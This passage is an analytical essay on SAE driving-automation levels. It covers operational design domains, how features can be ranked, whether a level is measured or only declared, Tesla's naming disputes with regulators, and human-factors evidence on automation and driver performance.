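where D₁ is the set of values for the first attribute, and so on. If a road can be a motorway, regional or rural, and pedestrians can be present or absent, there are 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. The ODD is the subset of combinations that satisfy the manufacturer's specification. In Shakeri's example, the system may operate only on motorways, without pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. The first two conditions leave one of the six combinations, and the speed limit narrows it further.

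Specifications in this scheme combine statements with "and" and "not", which is enough to express limits that depend on each other. "If it is raining, drive at no more than 60 km/h" means the same as "not both rain and a speed above 60 km/h". A feature that can drive faster in dry weather therefore still has one ODD.

Shakeri also argues that ISO 34503 and PAS 1883 are wrong to call their lists ODD taxonomies. The lists classify roads, weather and traffic in general, while an ODD belongs to a particular system. The distinction helps when comparing features. If two manufacturers describe their features with the same attributes, anyone can check whether one feature's domain contains the other's.

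While driving, a system can check whether the current combination of conditions belongs to its ODD. But SAE International doesn't count every departure from those conditions as an exit from the ODD. Its example is a Level 3 feature that requires visible lane lines. The feature may continue through a short stretch of faded lines by using a map or following the car ahead, and it prompts the user to take over only if the lines stay hidden for longer. A check of current conditions alone would report an exit as soon as the lines disappeared. Shakeri leaves such time-dependent conditions to future work.

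Engineers also have to decide how to treat conditions that a specification does not mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, a format from the standards association ASAM. The restrictive mode excludes any condition that is not listed, and the permissive mode includes it. Skoglund and colleagues use a restrictive definition, while Shakeri assumes a permissive one.

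The choice between the restrictive and permissive modes can decide whether one domain contains another. Suppose one feature's specification allows motorways up to 60 km/h and does not mention rain, while another's allows motorways up to 95 km/h and excludes rain. In the restrictive mode, neither feature works in rain, so the faster feature's domain contains the slower one's. In the permissive mode, the slower feature works in rain, so neither domain contains the other.

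### When one feature outranks another

If a feature's description consists of a level and an ODD, a ranking should respect both. One feature then ranks at least as high as another only if its level is at least as high and its ODD contains the other's. Write L for a feature's level and O for its ODD. Feature Y ranks at least as high as feature X when

L(X) ≤ L(Y) and O(X) ⊆ O(Y).

The symbol ⊆ means that every combination of conditions in X's domain is also in Y's. This rule produces only a partial order of usage specifications, but the order is consistent, so if Z ranks above Y and Y ranks above X, then Z ranks above X. Level 1 needs one exception, because lane centring and adaptive cruise control are both Level 1 but perform different functions.

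Consider four invented features. Where weather matters, they all need fair weather.

- A is Level 3 on motorways at up to 60 km/h.
- B is Level 3 on motorways at up to 95 km/h.
- C is Level 4 parking in one particular garage.
- D is Level 2 on all roads at any legal speed.

| Pair | Higher level | Wider domain | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Same | B | B above A |
| A and C | C | Neither contains the other | None |
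| A and D | A | D | None |
| B and C | C | Neither contains the other | None |
| B and D | B | D | None |
| C and D | C | D, if the garage counts as a road; otherwise neither | None |

Given their domains, only one of the six pairs, A and B, can be ranked. The level numbers alone would have tied A and B and ranked the other five pairs, with C first and D last.

B outranks A for anyone who wants the car to do more of the driving, since B can take over whenever A can and also at higher speeds. For the other pairs, the better feature depends on the trip. Suppose a commuter's hour-long journey includes 15 minutes on a motorway below 60 km/h, 20 minutes on a motorway between 60 and 95 km/h, 22 minutes on other roads and 3 minutes parking in C's garage. If the commuter wants time without having to watch the road, B provides 35 minutes, A 15, C 3 and D none. If any help with steering and speed counts,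 D moves from last to first, with at least 57 minutes, and the others keep the same times.

Giving each feature a single score would rank every pair, but someone would have to decide how much each kind of trip matters and how much not having to supervise is worth, and people would choose different weights. The partial order uses no weights, so it includes only the comparisons that hold for every trip. Similarly, in the earlier fleet example, a comparison of means was safe only if it held under every relabelling that kept the order.

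A specification that includes more conditions gives a buyer more information about each feature, but probably makes it less likely that one feature's domain contains the other's. Suppose two features at the same level have limits on n conditions, and a coin toss decides which has the wider limit on each. One domain contains the other only if the same feature wins every toss, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is one in two for two conditions and one in 32 for six. Real limits are not independent, since a better sensor may help both at night and in rain, so one domain may contain the other more often in practice.

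Even when the rule ranks two features, it compares only what their manufacturers designed them to do and where, not how well they drive. An ODD specifies where a system may operate but not what it must demonstrably do there (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026, *From Operational Design Domain to Action*). Two features with identical usage specifications could therefore respond very differently to a swerving cyclist.

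### A robotaxi and a parking garage

Betz and colleagues combine level and domain in one short code. It begins with the SAE level, then describes the domain, and ends with a rating of technical maturity from 1 to 9. They considered ISO 34503 too detailed for comparing existing systems, so they reduced it to six categories for describing the domain: country, road users, road types, environmental conditions, speed and additional requirements. They used the code to describe several systems as they stood in 2024, including Waymo's robotaxis, which had been in commercial service in San Francisco since August 2023.

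| | Waymo robotaxi | Valet parking in a garage people also use | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Place | San Francisco only | Any country | Germany and the United States |
| Roads | Highways and city streets | Specially marked garage lanes | Highways without construction sites |
| Conditions | Day and night, dry or wet; no ice, snow or fog | No limits | Daylight and dry roads |
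| Speed | Below 60 km/h | Below 7 km/h | Below 60 km/h |
| Other requirements | None | None | A vehicle ahead and no glare |

The robotaxi and the parking system are both Level 4, but neither can replace the other. The robotaxi carries passengers through a city at night and in the rain, while the parking system moves an empty car around a garage at about walking pace. Neither system's domain contains the other's, so the rule doesn't rank one above the other.

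The parking system has no listed limits on country or weather, so those entries look broader than the robotaxi's. The weather entry is misleading because the code uses the same symbol for "all weather and light conditions" and "not applicable", and weather doesn't apply inside a garage. A reader who compared the codes symbol by symbol would wrongly conclude that the parking system can drive in snow.

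A strict rule that ranks two systems only when one's domain contains the other's cannot rank the Mercedes-Benz feature against the robotaxi, although many people would call the robotaxi more capable. In their own test, Betz and colleagues found that the Mercedes-Benz feature needed a vehicle in front and asked the driver to take over before construction sites, on wet roads, in cold weather and in glare. The robotaxi had a higher level and could drive at night, in rain and on city streets. But the Mercedes-Benz feature worked on German motorways, where the robotaxi did not operate, so neither domain contained the other.

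If geographical limits were ignored, the robotaxi would do better on nearly every entry in the table. Ignoring them is reasonable for someone comparing the technology, as long as the system could drive elsewhere with little extra work, but it doesn't help a driver in Munich who needs a system that works there. Whether to include geography depends on the question being asked, as the order of the levels did.

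The table also shows why a level is a poor measure of progress. If a robotaxi company extends its service to another city, to faster roads or to snow, the domain grows but the level remains 4. The level would rise to 5 only if the company removed every limit on the domain.

### Letters after Level 4

Chen and colleagues propose dividing Level 4 into five sub-levels instead of adding a separate description of the domain. The sub-levels are ordered from the most structured surroundings to the least.

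| Sub-level | Surroundings |
|---|---|
| 4-A | Dedicated guideways, with exclusive lanes and full support from intelligent infrastructure |
| 4-B | Expressways, where surrounding vehicles move in the same direction |
| 4-C | Well-structured roads, with clear markings and signals but many pedestrians and cyclists |
| 4-D | Limited-structured roads, such as rural roads with missing or hidden markings |
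| 4-E | Disorganised areas, with crowds and little room to drive |

These letters would separate the simple vehicle in the tunnel (4-A) from a city robotaxi (4-C). Unlike fractional levels, they also keep the division of roles between user and system clear, since nobody has to be ready to take over at any of the five sub-levels.

But the letters imply an order that the domains may not have. A slow shuttle might be able to move through a crowded square (4-E) but not join an expressway (4-B). Chen and colleagues note that expressways require decisions at high speed, while city streets require a vehicle to deal with more varied situations. So a vehicle that can handle surroundings with a higher letter may not be able to handle all those with lower letters.

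The letters also convey little about other limits. Two robotaxis could both be 4-C even if only one works in rain. The newer *Supplemental Taxonomy for SAE L3-L4* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers more. It grades Level 3 and 4 features in five tiers, A to E, according to their built, natural and traffic environments, and experts assess how favourable each environment is. But combining three kinds of environment in one tier again collapses several axes, and the result depends on how the experts weigh a bad road against bad weather.

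The letters would work better as a list than as a ranking. Chen and colleagues come close to this when they recommend that manufacturers tell customers in which infrastructure environments a Level 4 vehicle can operate safely. Labeling a vehicle "4-B and 4-C" would mean that it is suitable for expressways and city streets, and would leave open whether it is suitable for guideways. One vehicle would outrank another on surroundings only if its list included everything on the other's. This is the containment rule applied to five coarse categories.

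### How unlimited is Level 5?

People often describe Level 5 more strictly than the standard does. Betz and colleagues take it to mean driving everywhere, at any time and in every condition, and do not expect it for decades. The standard requires only what a typically skilled driver could manage within one region of the world. One of SAE International's examples is a Level 5 vehicle that can drive on all mapped roads in the United States that a human driver could navigate. Such a vehicle appears not to have to drive on a new road until it is mapped.

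According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, ISO 34503 does not require an ODD definition for Level 5 because the domain is unlimited. But a buyer would need to know the region, whether the system depends on maps, and which weather the manufacturer considers manageable for a typical driver. These limit where and when the vehicle can be used, even if the standard does not call them an ODD.

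Legal and commercial limits are harder to classify. A Level 5 vehicle may stop at a national border for legal reasons or because its manufacturer sees no business case for expanding abroad. SAE International reasons that such a border does not reflect any limit of the technology. But according to a footnote in section 6, an ODD may itself reflect business considerations, such as revenue and risk management.

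Suppose a company has a system that could drive anywhere in the country, but it offers rides only in one profitable city. The system is Level 5 by the reasoning about national borders, because the technology does not impose the limit. But the footnote allows the city boundary to be part of the system's ODD, which would make it Level 4. The phrase "region of the world" suggests that one city is too small for Level 5, but the standard does not specify how large a region must be.

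Most of these difficulties would disappear if the domain had its own axis. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in their domains, so Level 5 would then be unnecessary. It would be Level 4 with a very large domain, and the manufacturer would have to state how large that domain is.

Level 5 is not the top of every ranking, although keeping the level and domain together makes it look that way. A Level 5 system for Japan has a higher level than a robotaxi that works only in San Francisco. But the Level 5 system's domain need not include any street in San Francisco, so it does not outrank the robotaxi under the containment rule.

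## Can a feature's level be measured, or only declared?

The manufacturer specifies both parts of a usage specification, the level and the domain. In section 8.2 of the 2021 edition, SAE International writes that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect design intent, meaning how the manufacturer meant the user and system to divide their roles. It adds that no complete set of tests can conclusively identify or verify the level of a feature that performs the whole driving task.

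### Why tests cannot settle the level

SAE International gives no argument for this claim, but an example can support it. Suppose two cars each drive on a motorway for an hour without a mistake. In the first, a driver supervises a Level 2 feature and never has to step in. In the second, a passenger sleeps while a Level 4 feature drives. Someone who records only how the cars move cannot tell the two features apart. The features differ in who would have to act if something went wrong, and a drive in which nothing goes wrong doesn't show this.

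A tester could make something go wrong, for example by disabling a sensor while the person in the car does nothing. But a Level 4 feature has to reach a minimal risk condition whenever necessary, and no finite number of successes can establish "whenever". Let p be the probability that the feature fails in one emergency. If emergencies are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

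(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

After 300 successes, the feature could still fail in about one emergency in a hundred. Real emergencies also differ from one another and from those a tester thinks of.

The lowest levels are easier to test. A few minutes on the road will usually show whether a feature controls either steering or speed (Level 1) or both (Level 2). SAE International's statement about tests concerns only Levels 3 to 5, although the heading above it covers every level.

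### Failures that leave the level unchanged

A level describes the roles that people and systems are expected to play, whether or not they play them well. So a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Section 8.2 applies this principle to three harder cases.

A Level 5 feature may come to a road it cannot handle. SAE International does not "automatically" demote it to Level 4, but doesn't specify how many such roads would be too many. The manufacturer's response may matter more than the failure. The feature remains Level 5 if the manufacturer repairs the software, but becomes Level 4 if the manufacturer programs it to avoid that kind of road, because its operational design domain then has a limit.

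In the second case, the user of a Level 3 feature falls asleep in the driver's seat and can no longer respond to a request to intervene, but is still the fallback-ready user. Reclassifying the user as a passenger would release them from a duty because they neglected it, and would raise the feature to Level 4 without any change to the car.

The third case is a test car with a feature that the manufacturer intends to sell as Level 4. A test driver watches the road and intervenes when necessary, as a driver would at Level 2. SAE International says this supervision does not make the feature Level 2, because the level corresponds to the "production design intent".

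### When is a label a measurement?

Psychologists face a similar problem with attributes such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. They judge a test by its reliability and its construct validity. Reliability is consistency, for example whether two examiners give the same person the same score. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the attribute it is supposed to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid, just as a thermometer above a radiator can give consistent readings that don't show how cold it is outside.

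Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity to a wide audience in their 1955 paper *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They proposed validating a test by checking predictions that follow from a theory of the attribute it is meant to measure. If people with high anxiety scores are no more nervous than others before an operation, something is wrong with the test, the theory or the study. A single failed prediction does not show which, but if researchers blame every failure on the test or the study, the theory is no longer informative.

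Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, so the same score may be valid for one purpose but not another. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued more narrowly that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results.

Critics say automation levels fail as measurements. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, describe such frameworks as "abstractions suffering a crisis of confidence". They were writing about levels of automation in general, in reply to a defence by the engineer David Kaber. The criticism can be made more exact for section 8.2. If no observation could show that a feature's level is wrong, assigning the level is not measurement.

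This is largely right about driving performance. A feature can fail on a road, or its user can fail to respond, without changing the feature's level. The word "automatically" allows a manufacturer to reconsider the level after many failures, but the standard sets no threshold at which the manufacturer must do so.

The charge is too broad if "observation" includes evidence about the design. In section 8.1, SAE International allows one to say that a feature "does not meet the definition of Level 4" if it occasionally relies on a remote person for fallback. An investigator could discover such reliance from an operations centre's staffing plans and records. A claim of Level 3 is also wrong if the manufacturer tells the user to watch the road at all times. Evidence can therefore refute a declared level, but it mostly concerns what the manufacturer planned, and the manufacturer holds most of it.

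Borsboom's condition helps to determine when a declared level is a measurement. The attribute being measured is the division of roles in the design, which exists in the engineers' requirements, the alerts and the backup systems. If someone assigns the level by examining these and applying the SAE criteria, differences in design cause differences in the label. But if a company's lawyers choose the label that brings the lightest rules, the label does not depend on the design, though it might still be correct by chance.

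Even a valid measurement of design intent would not measure capability. A company can sincerely design a feature to reach a minimal risk condition without help, but build one that often fails to do so. Messick's point applies here, because "Level 4" may be a valid basis for telling passengers that the feature is designed not to need them awake, but a poor basis for concluding that sleeping is safe.

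### The dispute over test cars

In a wider critique of the levels, Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, social researchers who have interviewed developers of self-driving cars, reject SAE International's treatment of prototypes. They argue that a car that needs a backup driver to stay safe is at most Level 3 in practice, whatever its developers hope it will become. They point out that the test driver faces the usual hazards of shared driving, including complacency, confusion about which mode the car is in, and difficult handovers.

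Under SAE International's rule, a feature keeps one level even if a developer tests the same software with a driver on Monday and without one on Tuesday. This is practical because engineers can discuss the feature's design without asking who was in the car. It would also be odd if a cautious company lowered its feature's level by adding a safety driver that the feature didn't need.

But Stayton and Stilgoe's argument concerns cars that do need the driver, and the intended product is irrelevant to people near such a car. If the test driver looks away and the software misses a cyclist, the cyclist is in danger even if a later version should not need supervision. Their "Level 3" may even understate the driver's duty, since the test driver in SAE International's example must supervise the feature, which is the driver's role at Level 2.

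One side is describing the feature's design, and the other is describing the work a person has to do during the test. A description such as "designed for Level 4, currently supervised by a test driver" covers both. The developer should not be able to shorten this to "Level 4" when applying for permission to test or describing the risks to the public.

The standard still has a weakness. Design intent refers to a future product, so a company can call a prototype Level 4 before the prototype can do what Level 4 requires. The label is the same whether the company has a serious engineering plan or only an ambition. Outsiders can tell which it has only if they can examine the plan, for example to see whether the car has backup brakes and steering in case the main ones fail.

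### Do researchers agree on the levels?

If the manufacturer alone decides a feature's level, other people can still try to report it consistently, but this is difficult because manufacturers often do not state the level where users would look for it. SAE International expects manufacturers to communicate a feature's capabilities and limitations through means such as the owner's manual. Kim and colleagues examined manuals for Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPilot Assist, and found that the manuals used the manufacturers' own product names instead of the SAE levels. Researchers then have to infer the level from a description of the feature.

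In a 2023 conference paper, Parker and colleagues studied how researchers use the levels. Kim and colleagues report that Parker's team found that inconsistent descriptions of how automation works may prevent even researchers from identifying its actual level, which makes studies harder to interpret and replicate. Richardson, Fidock and Gunawan (2025) reviewed the literature on automation levels more generally and found limitations that can cause confusion when people interpret and apply the levels. These findings give reason to expect inconsistent classification, but they don't show how often two researchers would assign different levels to the same feature.

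That estimate would need two people to classify the same features independently, and a correction for agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is a common one:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two researchers classify 100 features, and each assigns 90 to Level 2 and 10 to Level 3. If they agree on 84, that looks respectable. But chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, so κ is only (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. They agree on just two of the ten features that each placed at Level 3.

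High agreement between two researchers would not show that they had measured a feature's level. If both copied the level from the same press release, κ would be 1 even though neither had assessed the feature. A useful study would give them the technical documents, hide the declared level, and compare their answers with each other and with the manufacturer's.

Terminology causes some of the trouble. Kim and colleagues write that lane keeping assistance counts as Level 1, and that combining it with adaptive cruise control gives Level 2. SAE International explicitly excludes lane keeping assistance from its taxonomy because it uses the term for a momentary intervention. Kim and colleagues use the term for a function that keeps the car centred, which would be Level 1 if it did so continuously. They and SAE International probably agree about the function, but a reader who relied on the name would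 assign the wrong level.

If a study uses the term "self-driving" without defining it, nobody can reliably translate its results into levels. J3016 rejects the term because people use it in three ways: for cars with no driver present, for cars in which no user is performing the driving task, and for cars in which a system performs any part of that task. The last meaning includes adaptive cruise control, which is Level 1. Streetsblog USA's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), an opinion article, criticises a study that cites J3016 but builds its question around "self-driving".

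### Tesla's two descriptions

A manufacturer can describe the same product in different ways, as Tesla did with its driver-supervised software. In letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles in late 2020, Tesla classified its feature for driving on city streets as Level 2 and said it expected the final release to remain Level 2. But the feature was part of a package called "Full Self-Driving Capability".

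According to a DMV statement in SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case* (2026), Tesla's marketing from May 2021 also described the system as "designed to be able to" make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Taken literally, this describes a design intent of at least Level 4, because the user of a Level 3 feature must act when the system requests it.

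Section 8.2 contains no rule for choosing between a manufacturer's conflicting declarations. Treating the cars as prototypes of a product that will one day need no supervision does not reconcile them, because customers had bought these cars and Tesla wrote in its letters that it expected even the final version to need a driver. Level 2 fits the letters and the supervised product, but not the advertisement.

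The DMV alleged that Tesla's advertising was misleading because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla published it, and still cannot. The DMV did not have to choose a level to make this claim, and Tesla's intentions cannot settle it, because it concerns what the cars can do.

The DMV filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. The judge concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and violated state law, and proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturer's licence and gave Tesla 60 days to act on its use of "Autopilot".

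In February 2026, the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid a license suspension. California is Tesla's largest American market (Fox Business, *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*, 2026), so the company had a strong reason to comply. It had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

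Tesla still used the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States in October 2026, but in Europe it had changed the name to "Tesla Assisted Driving" after Germany called the old one misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Neither name affects the feature's level. The European name describes the driver's role fairly well, while the American name needs "(Supervised)" to correct what "Full Self-Driving" implies.

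Buyers have had more difficulty in court. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ended buyers' right to sue as a group in a lawsuit alleging that Tesla had deceived them into believing its cars could fully drive themselves. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so because the buyers had not proved that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware. That reason leaves open whether the statement was true.

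### When a declaration is enough

Defenders of the standard can reply that a taxonomy of responsibilities need not measure anything. A beach sign can show which stretch a lifeguard is responsible for without measuring how well the lifeguard swims, and a lifeguard who falls asleep is still responsible for that stretch. SAE International similarly calls its levels "a convention based upon reasoned agreement" that implies no judgement of a system's performance.

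This reply is enough for anyone who only needs to know who has to do what. A court deciding who neglected a duty, for example, first has to know who had it. The court needs a clear assignment of roles more than a score, and a level that changed after every mistake would make that assignment less clear. The manufacturer is the obvious party to assign the roles, as long as it tells users and regulators the same thing.

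A declared level is not sufficient evidence that a system can carry out its role. A regulator deciding whether cars may drive without anyone on standby needs to know how they behave when something fails. Two Level 3 systems may have different functions and safety measures, as Kim and colleagues point out, so a test of one cannot replace a test of the other.

The declared level is still useful to this regulator because it determines what to test. The promises in the table follow from the SAE definitions, and the tests are examples of how a regulator might check them within the feature's declared domain.

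| Declared level | What the manufacturer promises | What a regulator could test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises | Whether the driver can take over at once, and whether the design keeps drivers attentive |
| 3 | The system drives and requests help in time | Whether requests come early enough for ordinary users to respond |
| 4 | The system handles the fallback without help | Whether it reaches a minimal risk condition after simulated faults when nobody responds |
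| 5 | The same, without a domain limit | The same, on a broad sample of roads and in varied weather |

None of these tests would conclusively verify a level, for the reasons behind section 8.2, but a regulator doesn't need them to. It can require a failure rate below some limit, with a stated degree of confidence, and refuse permission if the feature doesn't meet that requirement. A feature that is unfit for the road could still be Level 4 by design.

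Regulators already seem to work roughly this way. Kim and colleagues found that policymakers often turn from the levels to specific features and requirements when they write rules. The finding is only suggestive, because it comes mainly from a workshop with seven experts in Europe, but it fits the difference between assigning a role and checking performance.

A regulator has to be careful about letting a company's declaration decide whether any test applies. SAE International notes that some American states define "autonomous" vehicles roughly as those with features at Level 3 or above. Under such a law, a company that declares Level 2 may avoid the rules for autonomous vehicles and leave the driver responsible for supervision, while a company that wants to impress investors has a reason to declare Level 4. The regulator should therefore be able to inspect the design documents behind low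 declarations as well as high ones, and compare both with what the company tells its customers.

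## Does a higher level predict safety, difficulty or driver performance?

The SAE levels rank how much of the driving a manufacturer has designed a feature to do. A ranking can be correct without predicting anything else. Alphabetical order, for example, ranks all the drivers in a town but doesn't help an insurer work out which of them will crash. People often expect the SAE levels to predict how well drivers cope when a system fails, how hard a feature is to build, or how safe it is. If they did, the levels would have predictive validity for those outcomes, whatever the standard says about hierarchy.

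### Degrees of automation

Engineers numbered levels of automation long before SAE International did. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles remotely, describes ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. At the lowest level, the person decides and acts. At higher levels, the computer lists the options, recommends one, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person objects in time. At the highest level, the computer acts alone and decides whether to tell the person.

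In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added a second dimension by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A car that highlights a pedestrian on a night-vision display automates some of the first stage. A warning that the pedestrian is about to step into the road belongs to the second, a recommendation to brake to the third, and braking to the fourth.

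Human-factors researchers combine the two dimensions into a "degree of automation". One system has a higher degree than another if it automates later stages, has a higher level within a stage, or both. If one system has a higher level at an early stage but the other automates a later stage at a lower level, this definition doesn't rank them. The degree of automation is therefore a partial order, like the ranking of features by level and operational design domain (ODD).

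Researchers who use this ranking predict a "lumberjack effect", so called because taller trees fall harder. As the degree of automation rises, people and machines together should perform better while the automation works, and the person's workload should fall. But when the automation fails, the person should perform worse, because they have lost situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what the system is doing.

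Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, base their case for this prediction on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Onnasch led in 2014. It measured each relationship with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Without ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Three degrees of automation make three pairs. If performance improves at every step, τ is 1. If only the two highest degrees are in the wrong order, two pairs match the expected order and one reverses it, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Tau uses only the order of the degrees, not the distances between them, so it suits an ordinal scale.

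| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Average τ | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after the automation fails | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

All four averages were in the predicted direction, but the results of individual experiments often were not. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and showed no relationship in four. Tau also does not measure the size of an effect. The meta-analysis counted any statistically significant difference between two degrees as a difference in rank, however small it was, and treated the rest as ties.

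The trade-off was strongest in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. The average was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, but the second figure comes from only two of the six experiments.

### A test in a nuclear control room

Most participants were students who had learned the task for the experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Routine performance improved with the degree of automation in only one of the four, which tested airline pilots. Only one of the four measured performance after a failure. It tested air traffic controllers and found that the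 degree of automation made no difference.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. Eight crews worked through realistic procedures by hand and with three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, when it was predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and performance after a failure did not appear.

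Wickens and colleagues dispute that this was a proper test. Their main objection is that the lumberjack effect is about people whose automation fails, but in the simulator a valve in the plant got stuck while the computer support kept working. A similar test in a car would show whether adaptive cruise control makes drivers slower to notice a burst tyre. It would not show whether they would notice that the cruise control had missed a stopped lorry.

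They also object that situation awareness was measured by asking operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so performance after the failure couldn't be compared with it, and eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews' ratings of their own experience fitted the lumberjack effect.

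Jamieson and Skraaning remained sceptical in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). To address the complaint about sample size, they added data from two more scenarios, and the degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time or task performance. Adding data does not resolve the objection about the valve. The experiment is good evidence against a general rule that more automation makes experts worse at handling trouble, but weaker evidence about what happens when the automation itself goes wrong. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex workplaces, although they note that aviation accident reports often list the same problems as possible causes.

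A single degree of automation may also be too little information to predict performance. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a simulated air-traffic task in which participants could have two kinds of automation at once. When the higher-degree automation failed, a lower-degree aid that highlighted aircraft could still help them. If the aid failed too, they were worse at detecting the problem, apparently because they had relied on it to direct their attention. The highest degree in use was the same in both cases, so it could not have predicted the difference.

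Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report to the American aviation regulator on several airlines that had taught pilots a simple hierarchy of automation levels. The airlines concluded from experience that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in different combinations. The airlines revised their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination without assigning it a level.

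### From operators to drivers

Even if the lumberjack effect is real, it does not make the SAE level a good predictor of driver performance. The effect concerns a person who must step in when automation fails. Drivers have that duty at Levels 1 and 2, and fallback-ready users have it at Level 3, perhaps after an hour without watching the road, but nobody has it at Level 4. The danger of a bad takeover might therefore increase up to Level 3 and then disappear, so a forecast that rose with every level would be wrong at Level 4.

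The boundary that stood out in the meta-analysis also matches the SAE levels poorly. A collision warning and automatic emergency braking are on opposite sides of it, because the warning analyses information while emergency braking chooses and carries out an action, yet both are Level 0. Adaptive cruise control is on the same side as emergency braking but is Level 1 because it works continuously.

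*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed results from earlier research on drivers using partial automation (Level 2). Some studies found that it left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on. These studies all concern the same level, so the level cannot explain why their results differ. The design of the system, the length of the drive and the driver's experience with the feature are more promising explanations.

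### The retreat from Level 3

A higher level does not always seem to be harder to reach. Waymo already runs a commercial Level 4 robotaxi service on open roads, while carmakers are withdrawing their Level 3 features.

BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 Personal Pilot with the 2026 facelift of the 7 Series, according to S&P Global. BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that there was not yet enough demand to make Level 3 profitable, but BMW would pursue it if a viable business model emerged. S&P Global also expects Mercedes-Benz to drop Drive Pilot from the facelifted S-Class and EQS, though it quotes no statement from the company. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025.

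Both German companies are putting more effort into Level 2. BMW's Motorway Assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes when the driver confirms with a glance. Mercedes-Benz and the chipmaker Nvidia have developed a system that assists on motorways and in cities. A driver who moves from Personal Pilot to Motorway Assistant drops from Level 3 to Level 2 and has to watch the road again, but gets help at much higher speeds.

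On the same roads and in the same conditions, Level 4 is at least as demanding for the machine as Level 3, because the machine must do everything a Level 3 system does and also handle the fallback. But a Level 3 system has to get a person who may be absorbed in a film driving again in time, and a Level 4 system does not. Which level is harder overall depends on whether engineers find that harder than building a reliable machine fallback.

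We can learn little about that from the withdrawals, because S&P Global attributes them mainly to cost, liability, regulation and weak demand. It judges that the early systems worked technically but could not earn enough to cover their costs. They cost the buyer €6,000 to €7,000, needed lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) as well as cameras and radar, and for a long time worked only in good weather at up to 60 km/h on approved German motorways.

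The commuter in the earlier example spends 15 minutes of each trip on a motorway below 60 km/h and another 20 minutes between 60 and 95 km/h. If they make 220 such trips a year, keep the car for five years and pay €6,500 for a Level 3 feature, a limit of 60 km/h gives them at most 275 hours without having to watch the road, at about €24 an hour. A limit of 95 km/h gives them about 640 hours, at about €10 an hour. The wider domain cuts the price of an hour by more than half, although the level is the same. Rain and darkness would raise both prices.

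A robotaxi company can spread the cost of its sensors over many paid trips a day, and it saves a driver's wages. It can also choose a city where the service is likely to be profitable, whereas a carmaker has to persuade buyers who drive in many different places. These advantages come from running a taxi fleet, so a private car with a Level 4 feature would not share them.

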